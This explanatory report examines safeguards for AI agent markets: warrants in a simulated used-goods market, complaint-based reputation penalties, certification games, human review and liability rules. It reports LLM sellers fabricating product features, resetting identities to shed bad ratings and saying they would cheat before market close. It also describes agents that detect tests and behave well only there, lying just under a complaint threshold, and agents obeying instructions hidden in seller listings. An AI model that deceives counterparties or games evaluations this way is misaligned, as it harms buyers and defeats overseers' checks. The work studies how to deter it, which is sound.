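Even a careful agent can't always check what a seller tells it, so markets also need rules that make false claims costly. For used cars, Rauba and colleagues mention seller warranties and "lemon laws", which protect people who buy defective vehicles. A warrant is somewhat like a warranty, but the seller deposits money on one specific claim and loses the deposit if the claim proves false.

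*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested warrants in a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. Each seller chose what quality to produce and what to advertise, and buyers discovered the true quality only after paying. In one version, buyers could rate sellers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant to any listing, and buyers could challenge the warrant for a fee. The prompts told sellers to maximise profit and buyers to maximise their own gain, so neither the sellers nor the buyers were default agents.

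The payoffs from each item are:

seller's profit = P(advertised) − C(true) − δ × E(advertised)

buyer's gain = V(true) − P(advertised) + δ × (E(advertised) − K)

P is the price, C the production cost, E the deposit, V the item's value to the buyer and K the $1 fee for a challenge. The price and deposit depend on the advertised quality, while the cost and value depend on the true quality. The term δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges a warrant and 0 otherwise. A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The deposit on a claim of high quality is $8.

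| Listing | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no successful challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

Suppose a buyer challenges a false warrant with probability p. A seller that passes off a low-quality item as high quality then earns 8 − 2 − 8p on average, compared with 8 − 4 for an honest high-quality item. The price is the same in both cases, so cheating earns less when 8p is greater than 2, meaning that buyers challenge more than one in four false warrants. In general, a warrant deters cheating when the chance of a challenge times the deposit exceeds the cost saved by cheating.

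That figure compares single items. Each seller also had $18 per round for production, enough for nine low-quality items or four high-quality ones. If deposits don't count against this budget, a seller earns 9 × (6 − 8p) from nine false claims and 16 from four honest items, so buyers would have to challenge slightly more than half of all false claims to make honesty more profitable. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that how deposits are financed affects the comparison.

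A buyer pays a $1 fee to challenge a claim and receives the $8 deposit if the claim is false, so a challenge is worthwhile whenever the chance that the claim is false exceeds one in eight. In this market, buyers already know the true quality when they decide whether to challenge. A warrant would be weaker for a credence good such as van repair, because an owner whose van runs again can't tell whether the expensive repair was necessary.

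### What happened in the simulated shop

Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. These are the average totals per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality items sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality items sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of false sales fell from about 13% to 3%. Preventing 32 false sales accounts for only about $127 of the buyers' extra $709, and most of the rest comes from additional high-quality items sold honestly. Sellers used only about 64% of their production budgets without warrants, compared with about 92% with them. Lei and colleagues don't explain this difference.

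The exact amount of deception is also uncertain because another table in the same paper reports 131.6 false listings per run in the market with ratings only. That is nearly three times the earlier figure, and the paper does not reconcile the two.

Ratings gave sellers little reason to be honest. Buyers could afford everything on sale and bought all of it, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. Lei and colleagues also asked sellers, outside the game, what they would do in various situations. Every seller said it would switch to low quality if the market were about to close, and in 63% of answers sellers chose to escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. These were hypothetical questions with two suggested answers, but in the game sellers did reset their identities about 11 times per run.

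Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which model sellers faced human buyers, and warrants reduced cheating there too.

### Claims without a warrant

Because the warrants were voluntary, a seller could advertise a low-quality item as high quality, attach no warrant and keep the full $6. Lei and colleagues point out that this is the most profitable strategy in a market where buyers purchase everything.

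Sellers appear to have gone unpenalized for every remaining false sale. The warrant market's totals are exactly what they would be if sellers earned $6 and buyers lost $4 on each false sale. No seller forfeited a deposit, unless the tables leave out forfeitures. The tables don't show how many listings carried a warrant, so it is unclear whether sellers made their false claims without warrants or buyers failed to challenge warranted ones.

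The drop in cheating can't come simply from sellers calculating their best option, since that was still to cheat. GPT-4o may have become more honest because its prompt now described warrants and penalties, or because it expected buyers to prefer warranted goods. A seller built to exploit the rules might cheat more.

Buyers can protect themselves from false claims by refusing any claim of high quality that comes without a warrant. Honest sellers then have a reason to attach a warrant, which costs them nothing if the claim is true, and sellers who make false claims without one get no sales. In the simulation, this policy would have made buyers reject some good deals, because most of the high-quality claims were honest. At the simulation's prices, accepting claims without a warrant is worthwhile if at least half of them are true.

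Lei and colleagues also posted messages about financial trouble in a channel that sellers could read. After a message about higher platform fees, false sales averaged 7.4 per run without warrants and zero with them. After a message about a loan payment due in seven days, false sales averaged 9.6 without warrants and 1.0 with them. Warrants made little difference after a message about a price war, when false sales averaged 9.8 without them and 8.0 with them. Lei and colleagues suggest that falling profit margins weaken the advantage of honesty. But the platform fixed all prices in the simulation, so the message could have changed only what sellers believed about their margins.

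### Penalties based on complaints

Warrants work only if someone can determine whether a claim was true. A platform often has only customer complaints to go on, and some of those are mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reputation penalty that relies on complaints alone.

Four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote competing listings based on product records from real brands. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features the models added were false, even when they were told to be honest. The same models also preferred false listings when they acted as buyers. Given an honest listing and a copy with one invented feature, each model chose the copy at least 80% of the time. The buyers had no evidence that the feature was invented, so this result shows how attractive false claims are to an agent that cannot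 check them.

Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which the platform displays as zero to five stars. Low-rated sellers get fewer customers. When the share of customers who complain rises above a threshold τ, the platform reduces the seller's reputation by:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ)

If the share of customers who complain is below the threshold τ, the seller receives no penalty and its reputation gradually recovers. The platform chooses c, the overall severity of penalties. In the experiments, satisfied customers complained by mistake about 5% of the time, so Yang and colleagues set τ at 0.075 to tolerate such errors. They set λ, which increases the penalty for sellers with higher reputations, at about 3.6 because customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when cheated. If 17.5% of customers complain, the penalty is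 4.6 × 0.1 × c for a five-star seller and 2.8 × 0.1 × c for a seller with two and a half stars.

With the threshold, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty on every complaint and 96% under three other reputation systems. The new penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

But the penalty alone barely changed what sellers wrote. It protected buyers by reducing the sales of sellers who lied. To change the sellers' behaviour, Yang and colleagues added a short note to a seller's prompt whenever its rating fell, with an instruction to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. An unrelated note added at the same moments had almost no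 effect.

The comparison of penalties also used sellers that received this note. On a real platform, the note would have to reach the seller's agent, and a dishonest operator could remove it. The result is therefore more useful against exaggeration by well-meaning firms' agents than against deliberate fraud.

Describing the penalty in the prompt was less effective. Sellers that were told in every round how false claims would reduce their sales often wrote that they should correct themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. An incentive check in a buyer's instructions could fail the same way. The agent might calculate a garage's margins correctly and still book the cheaper garage.

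The system fails when cheated customers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. This is a serious problem for credence goods, since few people complain about an unnecessary repair they believe they needed. The method for estimating mistaken complaints also assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The platform could therefore set the threshold so high that it tolerates fraud in a market like Erlei and Meub's, where almost every self-interested expert cheated.

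A seller could lie just often enough to stay below the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that the best such strategy would mislead about 2% of buyers under their standard settings and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. Models told to use this strategy lied too much and lost their reputations. Satisfied customers in the simulation complained only by mistake, so the results don't cover rivals who deliberately file false complaints.

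### Testing agents before release

A firm can test how its agent responds to incentives before trusting it with money. Chen, Hansen and Lu propose certifying agents through economic games in which testers vary the payoffs, roles and descriptions. These games measure what the agent does when interests conflict, which a developer's documentation may not reveal.

The certificate would cover a "deployment envelope", meaning a particular model version together with its instructions, tools, field of use and authority to act. It would expire when any of these changed. The narrow scope makes sense because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 responded in opposite ways to the same average prices, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused the double charges that Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid.

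For a purchasing agent, a test could offer pairs like Garage A and Garage B, with the higher markup sometimes on the cheap job and sometimes on the expensive one. Some sellers should be honest, or an agent that refuses everyone would get a perfect score. The test should report exploitation losses and the value of good deals refused. Running it with and without an objective prompt would show whether default agents are easier to exploit.

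Developers might train an agent to recognise standard games and behave well only in those. To counter this, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose drawing new payoffs and settings for every test, and treating deliberate test detection like the devices car makers have used to cheat emissions tests.

An agent that passes every test can still fail in deployment. GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it encountered in the Agent Money Benchmark. If those traps were independent and equally difficult, an agent that fails 2.3% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all of them. Such an agent would fail about 230 times in 10,000 similar encounters.

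To encourage testing, Chen, Hansen and Lu suggest that courts presume a certified developer was not negligent unless the injured party shows otherwise. A stricter system would require insurance for high-impact agents, which would give insurers a reason to demand independent tests. Either approach depends on how well the games predict behaviour in real markets. Chen, Hansen and Lu's evidence comes mainly from GPT-4o, and they say more work is needed to establish whether the results carry over.

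Testers should also check how an agent treats other parties. In a simulated pricing market, a version of GPT-4o trained to maximise its own payoff settled at monopoly prices. If certification tested only how well agents resist exploitation, agents that protect their principals but overcharge everyone else could pass.

### When human approval helps

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that frequent approval requests burden users, and that passing a decision to a person doesn't help if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to make it. Approval is most useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't. An employee at Anthropic's test shop could have phoned a board member and quickly learned that the meeting minutes were forged.

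Whether human review is worthwhile also depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose 5% of an agent's deals are bad, a bad deal loses 20% of the price, and a human reviewer catches half of them. Review then saves 0.5% of the price on average. If each review takes $2.50 worth of someone's time, it pays only for purchases above $500. To use this calculation, a firm would have to measure these rates for its own agent.

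For small purchases, a limit on total spending per seller or per day is more practical than reviewing each charge. Nobody would review the double charges of a tenth of a cent that Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid. A spending limit also stops a seller from splitting a large charge into small ones. Mirsky and colleagues similarly recommend letting users limit an agent's resources and tools without specifying each action.

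A useful summary for the reviewer would show the garage's estimated profit on each job, the alternatives, and which claims the agent has not verified. If the summary only repeats the seller's claim that every van gets a full repair, the reviewer can't judge that claim any better than the agent can.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, warns that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to notice an agent's mistakes.

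### Who bears the loss

The clearest official guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA also tells businesses to test agents before deploying them and to keep a person checking their decisions.

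A garage is therefore responsible if its agent lies to a private van owner. The guidance doesn't cover cases where the van owner also uses an agent and the garage deceives that agent. The CMA's research paper says consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions, which suggests a seller can't escape responsibility just because it misled a machine. But *AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, calls the treatment of such agents under UK law "uncertain and untested".

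The delivery firm in the van example is a business, so this guidance for consumer dealings doesn't settle its legal position. It would have to rely on its contract with the garage or on the general law. Even with a good claim, it could recover its money only if the garage could be found and was able to pay.

The US retailer Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that any order placed by its planned shopping assistant counts as authorised by the customer, even if the assistant made a mistake. The terms don't guarantee that the assistant "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances" (quoted in Tech Newsday, *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant*, 2026). Target chooses the assistant and earns money from the orders, so making customers pay for mistakes weakens its incentive to prevent them. However, customers can reduce the risk by checking their orders,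 and a retailer that had to refund every disputed order would also face false claims.

A seller's own agent may give too much away. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that businesses should have to honour promises made by their customer service chatbots under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind a business to what its representative appears entitled to promise. If businesses could disown such promises, they would have less reason to supervise their bots. The article also considers the objection that this liability would discourage businesses from experimenting with AI. Some customers also manipulate bots on purpose, as the reporters did with Claudius, and a rule that always enforced the bots' promises would reward those customers.

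Liability for agents' transactions remains a concern in the US and the UK. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (January 2025) asked whether an agreement binds the user when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its authority. In June 2026, Congressman Bill Foster was still worried about the lack of legal certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that a forum of four UK regulators said autonomous systems make liability, consent and user control less clear.

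Until the law is clearer, a firm can settle some of these questions by contract. It could agree with the agent's provider on who pays if the agent obeys instructions hidden in a seller's listing, and with a garage that payment depends on the van running.

### Protecting buyers through rules or better agents

Rules protect people who don't know their agent is weak, such as the Project Deal participants with the weaker model. Rules can also protect agents that ignore markups. Liability protected GPT-5.1 consumers in the one-shot markets, and verifiability protected them in the repeated markets.

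Enforcing rules costs money, however. A seller with 100 warranted high-quality items awaiting possible challenges would have $800 tied up in deposits, twice what the items cost to make. A large company could afford that more easily than a new one, so deposits might keep honest small sellers out. If a platform wrongly ruled against honest sellers more than one time in eight, buyers could profit by challenging every purchase. Protection for buyers also invites dishonest claims. Retail TouchPoints expects some shoppers to dispute valid purchases by falsely blaming their agent, which would add to fraud that it estimates already costs merchants $50 billion a year.

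Better agents can help where no rule applies, such as when the seller is foreign or the product is overpriced but honestly described. A rule against false claims would not have helped the Haiku agent that asked too little for its ruby. Vigilant buyers also give sellers a reason to offer fair terms, since a garage gains nothing by making its markups equal if its customers look only at prices.

Stronger models can cost more to run, though, and their extra vigilance may not be worth the money on small purchases. Much of a better bargainer's gain also comes from the other party. When an Opus agent paid $2.45 less than a Haiku agent for the same item, the seller received $2.45 less. People who couldn't afford the stronger model would tend to get worse deals. Avoiding an unnecessary or useless repair, by contrast, saves real resources.

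The two approaches can reinforce each other. Suppose each item in TruthMarketTwin is offered once, to a randomly chosen buyer, and a share v of buyers refuse high-quality claims without a warrant. A false, unwarranted claim then earns the seller 8 × (1 − v) − 2 on average, compared with 4 for an honest high-quality item with a warrant. Cheating becomes less profitable per item than honesty once more than a quarter of buyers insist on warrants, which also benefits the buyers who don't. The required share rises to slightly more than half if the seller can spend what it saves on production on making more low-quality items, and it would be higher still if sellers could offer rejected items to other buyers.
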